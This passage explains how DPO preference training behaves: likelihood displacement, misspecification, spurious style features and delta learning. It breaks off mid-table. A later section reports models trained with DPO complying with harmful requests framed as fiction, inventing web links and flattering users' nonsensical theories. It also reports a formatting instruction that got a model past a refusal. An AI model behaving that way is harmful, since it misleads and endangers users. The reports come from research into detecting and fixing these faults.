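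Training a model with DPO to prefer "No" over "Never" can make "No" less likely and "Yes" more likely, because of how the network represents text. The network stores a vector for every token and scores each possible next token by comparing its vector with the network's current internal state. A DPO step moves that state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. As a simplified example, suppose "No" has the vector (−1, 1), "Never" has (−2, 1) and "Yes" has (1, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (1, 0), and moving the state in that direction raises the score of "Yes" and lowers the score of "No". Another part of the update raises the score of "No" directly, but it can be too weak to offset the drop.

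For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity that they call the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle h_c, h_r \rangle - \lVert h_c \rVert^2.$$

Here h_c is the sum of the model's internal vectors along the chosen answer, and h_r is the same sum for the rejected one. A higher score means the model represents the two answers more alike. The team trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with low, medium or high scores. The log-probability of the chosen answers rose in the lowest-scoring group. In the other groups it fell, and it fell further the higher the group's score. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the effect, though earlier work had suggested it as the cause.

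Displacement, DPO's tendency to push the probabilities of both answers toward zero, is common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven works on it, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls it a critical issue for methods like DPO. However, it must often be harmless, because DPO has improved so many models.

Razin and colleagues also found that likelihood displacement can do harm when a model writes its own pairs. They tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model answered every request twice, and a judge model marked refusals as better. For more than 70 percent of the requests, both answers were refusals, so a reward model chose between them. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training requests from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma and from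 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama. Training only on the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. Training on an existing set of human-labeled answers from various other models also prevented it.

That last comparison goes against the usual advice to prefer on-policy data. It shows that on-policy sampling doesn't protect a model when the two answers in a pair are too similar, which becomes more likely as the model gets more consistent. The comparison doesn't prove that off-policy answers are safer, because the ready-made pairs differed from the models' own pairs in their labels as well as in the source of their answers.

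### When the mix of pairs decides the result

Displacement concerns the path training takes. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) describes another problem, which remains even with unlimited data, labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and perfect optimization.

The problem arises when the network cannot represent the best policy, which breaks one of the conditions for DPO's equivalence with RLHF. Gopalan and colleagues proved that DPO picks, from the rewards the network can represent, the one whose predicted choices are closest to the true ones. They measure closeness by the KL divergence for each pair of answers, weighted by how often that pair appears in the data. If the network can represent the true reward, the weights make no difference, because one policy fits every pair exactly. Otherwise the estimator is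 misspecified, and the network has to fit some pairs at the expense of others, depending on how often each pair appears.

Their example has three answers and a policy with a single adjustable number, θ. In terms of the basil question, let the drainage reply have a true reward of 3, the list of tips 2 and the fertilizer reply 1. The policy gives them probabilities proportional to

$$\text{drainage}: e^{-\theta}, \qquad \text{tips}: e^{\theta}, \qquad \text{fertilizer}: 1.$$

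At θ = 0, where training starts, all three replies are equally likely. A positive θ favors the tips, and a negative θ favors the drainage reply. No value of θ makes both more likely than the fertilizer reply, although both are better.

The implicit reward of the tips exceeds that of the fertilizer reply by βθ. The true difference is 1, so this pair alone has its lowest loss at βθ = 1. The drainage reply's implicit reward exceeds that of the tips by −2βθ. The true difference is again 1, which puts the lowest loss for that pair at βθ = −0.5. For the drainage and fertilizer replies, the same calculation gives βθ = −2. With β at 1, the outcomes are:

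| Pairs in the data | θ | Drainage | Tips | Fertilizer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| Almost all tips against fertilizer | 1 | 9% | 67% | 24% | 1.85 |
| Almost all drainage against tips | −0.5 | 51% | 19% | 31% | 2.20 |
| Almost all drainage against fertilizer | −2 | 87% | 2% | 12% | 2.75 |
| All three equally often | −0.43 | 48% | 21% | 31% | 2.17 |

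In the second row, every label is correct, yet the policy ends up worse than it began. The tips are better than the fertilizer reply, but the policy can only favor them by making the drainage reply rarer. Training makes the policy worse once the pair of tips and fertilizer appears about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs. RLHF with an accurate reward model would not have this problem, because it maximizes the average reward directly and would choose a negative θ whatever the mix of pairs.

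Coverage doesn't prevent the failure either. The starting policy gives every answer a one-third chance, so C can never exceed 3. The failure depends on how often each pair appears, which depends on which model wrote the answers. A source model that seldom mentions drainage will mostly produce pairs that compare tips with fertilizer. Developers can influence the mix by choosing which answers to compare. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) studies how to do this by generating a larger pool of answers for each prompt and spending a limited labeling budget on the most informative pairs.

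The example has one adjustable number and a language model has billions, so it proves that the failure is possible but doesn't show how common it is. AuxDPO, the remedy Gopalan and colleagues propose, provides some indirect evidence. It assigns every training answer an extra number that can absorb the part of the reward the network can't represent. A penalty restricts these numbers to adjustments that would not change the policy RLHF arrives at. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4 percent to 27.1 with DPO and to 39.3 with AuxDPO. When they trained on pairs made from MMLU-Pro questions instead, DPO reached 46.6 percent and AuxDPO 52.0. AuxDPO's advantage was larger when the training pairs did not come from MMLU-Pro, as the theory would suggest, although the extra parameters might also help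 for other reasons.

### How well the implicit reward carries over

A DPO policy can also act as a judge by choosing whichever of two answers has the higher implicit reward. Its accuracy on new pairs tests what it has learned about preferences. That accuracy also matters in practice, because some methods use the policy to label its own new training data.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared DPO's implicit reward model with an ordinary, explicit one. They trained both on one of three chat datasets, then tested them on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. The explicit model beat the implicit one in 52 percent of comparisons on familiar data and in more than 90 percent on unfamiliar data. They report that the implicit model's accuracy dropped by 3 percent on average, and 7 percent at most,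 on unfamiliar data.

Lin and colleagues then tested two kinds of shift separately. In one test, the prompts changed from Reddit posts to news articles. In the other, the prompts stayed the same but Llama-3-8B wrote the answers. The implicit reward did worse than the explicit reward model in both. The news result is compatible with the original DPO experiments, in which the DPO policy's performance dropped less than PPO's when moving from Reddit to news, because a policy can write well in its own style and still misjudge text in another. The original experiments measured the quality of the summaries the policy wrote, while Lin and colleagues measured how well it ranked summaries written by others.

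A later test found a more specific weakness. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Test data | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| New UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
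| Mathematics and programming | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implicit reward was less accurate on familiar topics, in both the original wording and new wording, but more accurate on new topics. A smaller experiment isolated the effect of wording. The team wrote four answers agreeing with a statement and four disagreeing with it, then trained models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit model stayed perfect, while the implicit reward was right only about 2 percent of the time, meaning it almost always ranked disagreement above agreement.

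An explicit reward model scores an answer from the network's internal summary of the whole answer, which mostly reflects meaning. DPO's implicit reward is instead a sum over the probabilities of particular tokens. Raising the probability of one phrase lowers the probability of phrases that could replace it, which often mean the same thing.

The study also ruled out the popular explanation that the implicit reward is worse because the model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. In its test, a model learned to recognize routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward was right 99.3 percent of the time on new examples, although the model could not produce a single correct route.

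A change of phrasing therefore hurts the implicit reward more than a change of subject does. If the pairs come from another model, much of what DPO learns may be tied to that model's wording, and the policy's own way of making the same point may become no more likely, or even less likely. That last step is an inference, since these tests measured only ranking. Lin and colleagues did test writing in one experiment, which started with Gemma-2B trained with DPO. They had it write new answers in two further rounds, using either the explicit or the implicit reward model to choose the pairs. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1 percent to 13.9 percent with the explicit reward model, but only to 11.1 percent with the implicit reward.

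### Fresh pairs from the current policy

The main remedy for pairs that don't match the policy is to let the policy write new ones as it learns. Online DPO repeats a short cycle:

1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. Let the current policy write two answers to each.
3. Ask a judge, which can be a person, a reward model or another language model, to choose between them.
4. Minimize the DPO loss on these new pairs.
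5. Start again with the updated policy.

Developers usually call DPO iterative when they run a few rounds with large batches and online when the batches are small, but the distinction isn't strict. Some keep the original reference model throughout, and others replace it with a more recent policy after each round. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes an option that takes less compute, in which developers generate one batch of the policy's own answers before training and mix it with existing off-policy data.

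*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* gives a theoretical reason why repeated rounds should help. After each round, the policy is somewhat closer to the best one, so its new answers cover the best policy's answers better and the next batch is more informative. A method that samples only from the starting policy does not get this improvement. In the worst case, the number of pairs it needs to reach an error of ε grows as C/ε², compared with C × ln(1/ε) for online DPO. Leaving out constants, an error of 0.1 takes 100 × C pairs offline and 2.3 × C online, and an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 × C offline and 4.6 × C online.

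The proof assumes that the policy belongs to a simple class that includes the best policy, that batches are large enough given the starting coverage, and that the judge's choices follow the true preferences. The same paper also qualifies the case for constant resampling by describing a method that chooses answers according to a design computed before training. This method needs only two rounds and no longer depends on C, so good coverage can come from planning as well as from the policy's own samples.

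Generating fresh pairs uses up much of the computation that DPO saves. In *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated which questions the current policy would learn most from and generated answers only for those. This cut the total computation to about a third without worsening results on 13 tests.

In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. They mainly study IPO, a variant of DPO with a fixed target for the margin. Given enough data, IPO raises an answer's probability according to its average win rate against the answers in the dataset. Suppose people narrowly prefer the drainage reply to each of the others, 55 percent of the time, but prefer the tips to the fertilizer reply 95 percent of the time. If 80 percent of the answers in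 the dataset recommend fertilizer and the other two replies make up 10 percent each, the drainage reply's average win rate is 54.5 percent and the tips' is 85.5 percent, so IPO favors the tips. If 80 percent of the answers are the drainage reply instead, IPO favors the drainage reply, with 51 percent against 50.5 for the tips. Training on a weak model's answers can therefore lead a policy to favor an answer that beats weak ones by a wide margin over the answer people like best.

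Sampling from the policy has its own risk, because each round shapes the data for the next. Chen and colleagues proved that when updates are aggressive and nearly all the data is on-policy, the policy can oscillate without settling if preferences form a cycle, or collapse onto a few answers if they form a clear ranking. They found similar behavior when they analyzed DPO. Smaller updates and some data from other sources can keep training stable.

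### On-policy against off-policy pairs in practice

Few experiments change only the author of the answers. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, come close. They tuned EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, on 20,000 prompts in each of seven languages. For every prompt the model wrote 64 answers, and a reward model scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, and an answer about two standard deviations below the average became the rejected one. The team then repeated the procedure with answers from a different model, aya-3B, and again used them to tune EuroLLM-9B. The table gives the change in score on EuroEval, a collection of language tests, after training on all seven languages together:

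| Language | EuroLLM-9B's own answers | aya-3B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| German | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| English | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Spanish | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| French | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Italian | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| Dutch | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Average | +0.4 | +0.2 |

On-policy pairs did better in five of the seven languages. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott call the contrast sharp and attribute it to which model wrote the data rather than to the data's quality. The table supports a weaker claim, because the average difference is about 0.2 points and the quality of the data probably differed too. aya-3B is much smaller than EuroLLM, so its best answers were probably worse. They also sampled aya-3B at a temperature of 0.1 and EuroLLM at 0.7, which would have made aya-3B's 64 answers more alike. Isolating the effect of authorship would require a second source model as good as EuroLLM, sampled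 in the same way.

The off-policy pairs did surprisingly little harm in the experiment. Supervised fine-tuning on aya-3B's highest-scoring answers lowered EuroLLM's score in every language, by between 3.4 and 10.3 points. DPO on pairs from the same source never lowered it by more than 0.7 points. Both answers in a pair share aya-3B's habits, so many of those habits cancel out when DPO compares the answers, whereas supervised fine-tuning copies them.

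Off-policy pairs can also supply good replies that the policy rarely produces. If the policy gives the drainage reply once in a thousand attempts, 64 samples have only a 6 percent chance of containing it, so a judge will rarely be able to choose it. A better model or a knowledgeable gardener can add it to the data directly. *Olmo 3* reported gains from pairs of Qwen answers, none of them on-policy, which is consistent with this. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) also found off-policy data more effective in some cases, depending on how far the model's preference tuning had progressed. It may make sense to start with outside answers, while the policy still has much to learn from them, and move to its own answers later, when the remaining mistakes are specific to it.

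### Prompts and labels stay as they were

Online DPO samples answers from the policy, but the prompts still come from a collection the developers chose, and the theoretical guarantees apply to an average over that collection. If it contains only tidy, machine-written questions about plants, every round of training will use those questions. The policy will never generate training answers to a prompt like "basil dying AGAIN", so no preference pair will correct the mistakes it makes on such prompts.

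The judge matters even more online than offline, because the policy keeps adapting to its choices. Fast convergence helps only if the judge prefers the right responses. If the judge favors long lists, the policy will learn to write them, and its next batch will contain more of them for the judge to choose from.

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott compared online DPO on Danish with training on a fixed set of EuroLLM's own answers, using the same reward model for both. The fixed set raised the score by about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score and varied more. They suspect that the policy was learning the reward model's errors. However, they generated 16 answers per prompt online and 64 for the fixed set, and they call the result suggestive.

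## How DPO learns surface features of machine-written answers

A policy may start writing long lists because the judge prefers them, but DPO can also produce this result when nobody prefers lists. Lists only need to be more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones. Some difference of this kind is almost certain when one model writes the chosen answers and another writes the rejected ones.

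### What the first update favors

A spurious feature is a property such as length or formatting that predicts which answer is the chosen one without making it better. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyzed how DPO picks up such features, using a simplified policy. Each answer has a set of numerical features φ, and the policy gives each feature a weight. Before the first update all margins are zero, so every pair counts equally, with a factor of one half, and the DPO gradient reduces to

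$$\nabla L = -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x, y_c) - \phi(x, y_r)\big].$$

Here μ is the average difference in features between chosen and rejected answers, so the first update adds weight to any feature with a higher average among the chosen answers. If chosen answers average 250 words and rejected ones 200, that update favors longer answers, whatever the reason for the extra 50 words.

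DPO learns formatting the same way. Suppose that in a set of pairs about wilting plants, 70 percent of the chosen answers and 40 percent of the rejected ones contain the right diagnosis, while 90 percent of the chosen answers and 30 percent of the rejected ones contain a bulleted list. The average difference is 0.3 for the right diagnosis and 0.6 for lists, so the first update raises the weight on lists twice as much as it raises the weight on the right diagnosis.

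Further training doesn't correct this. If diagnosis and lists vary independently, 42 percent of pairs have the right diagnosis only in the chosen answer and 12 percent only in the rejected one. For lists, the figures are 63 percent and 3 percent. The DPO loss is lowest when each feature adds to the implicit reward the natural logarithm of the ratio of its two percentages. That is 1.25 for the diagnosis and 3.04 for the list. Under the resulting policy, a correct answer without a list has only a 14 percent chance of beating a wrong answer with one. This matches the data, where the answer with the list wins six out of seven such pairs.

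Moya and colleagues call this first route mean bias. A second route, correlation leakage, can give weight to a feature that is equally common among chosen and rejected answers. Suppose correct answers tend to contain lists, but lists are equally common in both groups. Among equally correct answers, those with lists must then have been rejected more often, so the policy learns to avoid lists.

If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model for a reward that depends only on quality, and the policy can represent that reward, then the DPO loss is minimized with zero weight on any feature that merely correlates with quality. The first update still puts weight on such features, but training on enough data would remove it. The policy keeps relying on a feature only if the feature is linked to the label in a way that quality doesn't explain. Taking every chosen answer from one model and every rejected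 answer from another creates such a link for each surface feature that differs between the two models' answers.

More pairs from the same source do not remove DPO's reliance on surface features. Moya and colleagues split a deployed policy's shortfall into an estimation error, which shrinks as the dataset grows, and a shift error, which does not. The shift error does no harm as long as the surface features remain correlated with quality. To break that correlation, they built a task in which a language model chooses between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined the better hotel, but building age, lobby size and three other irrelevant properties were correlated with quality in the training pairs. After DPO, the model picked the better hotel 92 percent of the time on similar pairs, 74 percent when the correlation was removed, and 64 percent when it was reversed.

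### From two headings to eighty-one

DPO can also amplify a surface difference far beyond anything in the data. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on answers that differed in their number of bold section headings. Before training, the model averaged 5.9 headings per answer.

| Training | Headings in chosen answer | Headings in rejected answer | Headings the model then wrote |
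|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT moved the number of headings in the model's answers toward the number in the examples. DPO on pairs where the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected one had two made the model turn nearly every word into a heading. The DPO loss rewards moving in the direction of the difference between the two answers, and nothing in these pairs showed where to stop.

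Ordinary preference data has milder effects of this kind. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, the preference data of the Olmo 3 chat models. DPO increased the model's use of bold text, emojis, horizontal lines, tables and em dashes. When they altered training to suppress one of these features, the others usually became rarer too, which suggests the model had learned something closer to a general style than five separate habits.

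### The case for weak pairs

If DPO learns from the differences between chosen and rejected answers, it may work even when neither answer is good. The delta learning hypothesis is that a model can improve by training on pairs in which neither answer is better than its own, provided the chosen answer is better than the rejected one in some informative way. This difference in quality is the "delta".

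Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on preference pairs in which the larger of two models from the same family always supplied the chosen answer. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote the rejected ones. The trained model's average score on 11 tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which used answers from much larger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o labels, raised the same model's score to 63.0. The Olmo 3 developers later paired answers from a larger and a smaller model in the same way.

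One of the tests, AlpacaEval, uses a model judge that may reward style. Without AlpacaEval, both versions score 66.1, up from 61.7, so most of the gain must come from something else. The size rule was also a reasonable substitute for a judge. It agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5 percent of the pairs, and using GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9.

In a stricter test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained with its own answers marked as chosen and answers from the 3-billion-parameter Llama model marked as rejected, so the training data contained no answers better than it could already write. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, while reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2. Both changes are small but in the predicted directions.

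Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Results improved with the quality gap up to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then leveled off. Two pairings, Qwen 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the Tülu model worse. In those runs, the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers fell, an effect called likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suspect this is especially harmful when even the rejected answers are much better than the model's own, because training then pushes the model away from good behavior.

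They also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, in which a student learns to prefer one teacher's labels over those of a less accurate teacher. The difference between the two teachers points partly toward the truth and partly along their errors. Training helps if the part that points toward the truth outweighs the part of the errors that lines up with the student's own. In a space with many dimensions, most pairs of teachers meet this condition, because errors in random directions rarely line up. Real models meet it less reliably, because two models from one family can differ in the same stylistic habit across many prompts, and DPO learns such consistent differences.

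### What one pair of models gives away

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how much such a habit reveals. Take a feature that an answer either has or lacks, and use it alone to guess which answer is the chosen one. If only one answer has the feature, pick that one, and otherwise toss a coin. Let p_c and p_r be the rates at which the larger and the smaller model's answers have the feature. If the two models answer independently, the guess is right with probability

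$$\mathrm{Acc} = p_c(1 - p_r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p_c p_r + (1 - p_c)(1 - p_r)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_c - p_r).$$

With the list rates above, 0.9 for chosen answers and 0.3 for rejected ones, only the chosen answer has a list in 63 percent of pairs. In another 34 percent, both answers or neither have a list, so the guesser flips a coin and is right half the time, which adds 17 points. The guesser is right 80 percent of the time without any information about the content. If the smaller model uses a feature more, the guesser picks the answer without it, so only the size of the gap matters, not its direction. Adding prompts does not shrink the gap, because it comes from the two models.

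Overall rates can hide how well a surface feature predicts which model wrote an answer. If the larger model uses lists in 90 percent of mathematics answers and 30 percent of programming answers, and the smaller model does the reverse, both use lists 60 percent of the time in an evenly mixed dataset, so lists look useless as a predictor. A policy that can distinguish mathematics from programming can still use lists to identify the larger model's answer 80 percent of the time in each subject.

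When answers come from many generators, the gap varies from pair to pair, and only its average matters. If the gap is 0.6 for half the pairs and −0.4 for the other half, the average is 0.1 and the guess is right only 55 percent of the time. Pooling generators does not remove habits that correlate with quality across models. If stronger models usually write longer answers, length will still predict the label.

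To test this, Curci and colleagues kept the prompts of a preference dataset made for OLMo 2 1B and replaced the answers. The original answers came from many models, and a language model judged them. DPO on the original data raised OLMo 2 1B's average on four tests by 4.80 points. When the answers came from a single pair of models, the average change was −0.14 points, and the best of five pairs gained only 0.67. They then trained other models, evaluated them on seven tests, and added a third dataset with answers from nine generators and no judge. They sorted these generators into three tiers by benchmark scores and always marked the higher tier's answer as chosen.

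| Change in average score | Original data, with judge | Single pairs, mean of five | Nine generators, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

For the first three models, the larger pool recovered between 16 and 39 percent of the difference between single pairs and the original data, with much of the gain coming from the instruction-following test IFEval. Qwen1.5 4B lost about three points on one of the two mathematics tests and one of the two programming tests, while its scores on the other test of each kind barely changed. Diversity helps, but most of the original data's advantage probably comes from a judge that compares the actual answers.

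The training records are consistent with DPO learning a shortcut. On single-pair data, the implicit reward ranked the training pairs correctly far more often than on the original data, yet the policy improved less. The chosen answer was the longer one in 81 to 87 percent of the Qwen and Gemma pairs, compared with 55 percent of the original pairs. The OLMo 2 pairs had no such length gap but in most cases still produced much smaller gains than the original data, so the team looked at their formatting. For answers to school mathematics problems, a simple classifier using only 11 formatting features ranked a random chosen answer above a random rejected one 83 percent of the time in one dataset and every time in another.

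This evidence is indirect, since Curci and colleagues did not remove the formatting differences and train again. Geng and colleagues got the opposite result on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where their weak pairs raised the Tülu model's score from 76.0 to 83.4. The five models that Curci and colleagues tested with all five pairs gained at most 1.5 points on average, although Aya 23 8B, which they tested with only one pair, gained 5.1. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 271,000 prompts, while Curci and colleagues mostly trained smaller models, on at most 128,000 pairs from other generators. Neither team repeated the other's setup, so it is hard to say which difference matters. Delta learning clearly can work, but it seems less dependable than the first results suggested. The Olmo 3 developers mixed delta-learning pairs with judged ones and found that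 the two kinds complement each other.

### Predicting what a dataset will change

A classifier finds only the features its makers thought to include. In June 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published a method for finding other features before training begins, described in *Predictive Data Debugging* and the accompanying paper by Bhalla and colleagues.

The method relies on a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which match recognizable concepts. It works in four steps:

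1. Run every preference pair through the model as it stands after SFT, and record which features are active in each answer.
2. Group features that tend to occur together.
3. Group pairs whose answers involve similar concepts, regardless of which side each concept is on.
4. Within each group of pairs, test whether a concept leans toward the chosen side more than it does in the rest of the dataset.

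A strong lean predicts that DPO will make the concept more common. For Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, the predictions accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in how features changed after training (an R² of 0.9). A second version starts from groups of prompts, to catch behavior limited to one kind of request. Its R² was lower, at 0.58, partly because many of those groups make up only about 0.1 percent of the data. Both figures come from answers to Dolci's prompts, so they don't show how well the predictions hold for other text.

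The most serious finding was that DPO made models answer more harmful requests. Some Dolci prompts present a harmful request as fiction, and the chosen answer complies while the rejected one refuses. Bhalla and colleagues ran DPO on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using the Tülu 3 data for the largest and Dolci for the rest. General test scores rose, but the models also refused fewer harmless requests, so the increase in harmful answers was partly due to a broader decline in refusing.

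Other effects were narrower. The model gave more web links when people asked for help with sensitive matters, and nearly all the links the team checked were invented. It also began to praise users for nonsensical physics theories, although its general sycophancy scores barely changed. That small change seems at odds with the doubling of sycophantic agreement in Olmo's own 7-billion-parameter chat model, but the models and tests were different.

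Some faults could not be fixed even after they were identified. Reward shaping, which subtracts a score for the unwanted concept from the implicit reward, was the most reliable way to restore refusals of harmful requests while keeping much of the gain in general performance. Among the narrower faults, only invented links fell by a statistically reliable amount, and they remained more common than before DPO.

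In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri had earlier traced a similar fault in OLMo 2 7B. After SFT, the model refused to write false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain request but often complied if the user added a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. The researchers took the difference in internal activity between complying and refusing answers, averaged it over 150 requests, and searched for training pairs whose chosen and rejected answers differed in the same direction.

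Removing the 30,000 closest matches from the 378,000 pairs and repeating DPO reduced harmful answers by 63 percent. Swapping the labels on those pairs instead reduced harmful answers by 78 percent but slightly worsened performance in mathematics. The larger reduction suggests that many of the labels were wrong. Leaving out the data from four of the 20 models that had written the answers worked best, reducing harmful answers by 84 percent. A few models had evidently shaped the result despite the pool of 20.

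### Adding pairs that are ties

Filtering discards data and works only for known faults. Moya and colleagues propose tie training, which instead adds ties, pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features. Developers label the ties at random and leave the DPO loss unchanged.

At the start of training, the random labels on the ties cancel out. Once the policy starts to favor lists, the ties in which the list is the rejected answer have a lower margin and so a larger weight in the gradient. The ties as a whole then push the preference for lists back toward zero. In the example about wilting plants, adding one tie for every ordinary pair lowers the contribution of a list from 3.04 to 0.68, but lowers that of the right diagnosis only from 1.25 to 1.09. This raises the chance that a correct answer without a list beats a wrong answer with one from 14 percent to 60 percent.

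In the hotel task, ties raised accuracy from 64 to 87 percent when the correlation was reversed and from 74 to 83 percent when it was absent. Accuracy on pairs like those in training stayed at 92 percent. With ties, accuracy was oddly higher when the correlation was reversed than when it was absent, which may be because the test sets differ in difficulty.

The proof covers simple policies that stay close to their starting point. In practice, it is harder to find equally good answers that differ in the features the policy has come to rely on. Moya and colleagues built such ties by hand or with simple rules. Approximate ties also work, but the measure of quality used to build them limits how much they help. A commenter on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the paper, imagined developers who can observe only whether an answer looks good on careful inspection,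 not whether it is good. Someone who replied agreed that ties built this way would reduce reliance on what looks good at a glance, but could not teach the model to go beyond what looks good on careful inspection.

Some ties affect training much more than others. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) showed in *Selective Tie Learning* that a tie's effect is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the margin between its two answers under a policy already trained on the ordinary pairs. A tie with a margin of zero has no effect, and a margin of 2 has almost eight times the effect of a margin of 0.2. Their simplest method therefore runs DPO once, computes the margins of all candidate ties, keeps the ties with the largest margins, and trains again from the beginning.

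They tested it on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with reversed correlations. On a version of the hotel task, 500 selected ties gave 92.1 percent accuracy, compared with 74.6 percent for 500 random ones. In a second task, where the chosen answer was always the safer one and usually contained more emojis, the figures were 68.4 and 59.3 percent. Ranking by margin is the best strategy of its kind if the spurious differences among the ties follow a normal distribution shaped like the one in the training data. It also requires a pool of ties to choose from. The researchers could make one by swapping hotel details or deleting emojis, but rewriting an ordinary chat answer without changing its quality is much harder.

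### Reversing pairs that differ only in style

Some datasets already contain ties, where both answers are equally good but the label always favors the same kind of answer. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) describe such a case in *Style-Debiased DPO*, where they taught a model new facts. They first trained it on synthetic text about a set of documents, then used DPO to help it recall what it had learned. The chosen answers were reference answers in a fixed style, and the rejected ones were the model's own. About two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct, so ordinary DPO would mostly have penalized the model's wording, along with the correct facts in it.

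Their method asks a judge model whether each rejected answer agrees with the facts. If it is wrong, the pair stays as it is. If it is right, the method swaps the labels, so that the model's own answer becomes the preferred one, and multiplies the pair's loss by

$$w = \frac{p}{1 - p},$$

where p is the share of pairs whose rejected answer is wrong. Take five pairs, two with a wrong rejected answer and three with a correct one. Then p is 0.4 and w is two thirds. The two ordinary pairs push toward the reference style with a total strength of 2, and the three swapped pairs push against it with 3 × ⅔, which is also 2. The style signal cancels, and the factual signal from the two ordinary pairs remains.

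The cancellation is exact only on average and at the start of training, so Yamamoto and Kawahara also limited how far training went. The cancellation also requires that the judge sort the pairs correctly and that the style difference be the same in every pair. The second condition is plausible here because all the reference answers follow one template and a single model wrote all the rejected ones. This uniformity allows the style signal to cancel, though it also makes a single pair of generators risky for delta learning. With many generators, a single weight could not balance all their styles.

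On QuALITY, which asks questions about long stories, style-debiased DPO improved the model's accuracy, while ordinary DPO did not. Matching that improvement with more training on synthetic text would have taken a few dozen times as many tokens. On AToKE, which tests facts that change over time, such as who held an office in a given year, the method reached an overall accuracy of 98.2 percent, and the model could give the old fact or the new one depending on the period in the question. Models whose weights are edited directly with standard methods recall the old fact only about 2 percent of the time, and an improved version raises this to 20 to 30 percent, though those figures come from a different test procedure.

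## How well AI preference labels stand in for human ones

Tie training and style-debiased DPO both depend on knowing which answers are really better. In most recent preference data, a language model makes that judgment. How far it can replace people depends on how often it agrees with them and which pairs it gets wrong.

### From scores to pairs

Developers turned to AI labels to improve quality as well as to cut costs. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the early human-labeled datasets suffered from careless annotation. In late 2023, UltraFeedback addressed this by replacing the annotators with GPT-4, while HelpSteer kept people and added quality checks.

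Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, describe a procedure that many later datasets resemble:

1. Collect prompts, in this case 63,967 from six public datasets.
2. For each prompt, draw four models at random from a pool of 17 and let each write an answer. The pool ranged from Pythia 12B to GPT-4 and included several sizes of the same model families, so that one family's style would appear at different levels of quality.
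3. Show GPT-4 all four answers together, with a written standard for each score from 1 to 5. Ask for a score and a reason on four aspects: following instructions, truthfulness, honesty about uncertainty, and helpfulness.
4. Average each answer's four scores, then pair the best answer with a lower-scoring one.

For the question about the wilting basil, the scores might look like this:

| Answer | Instructions | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
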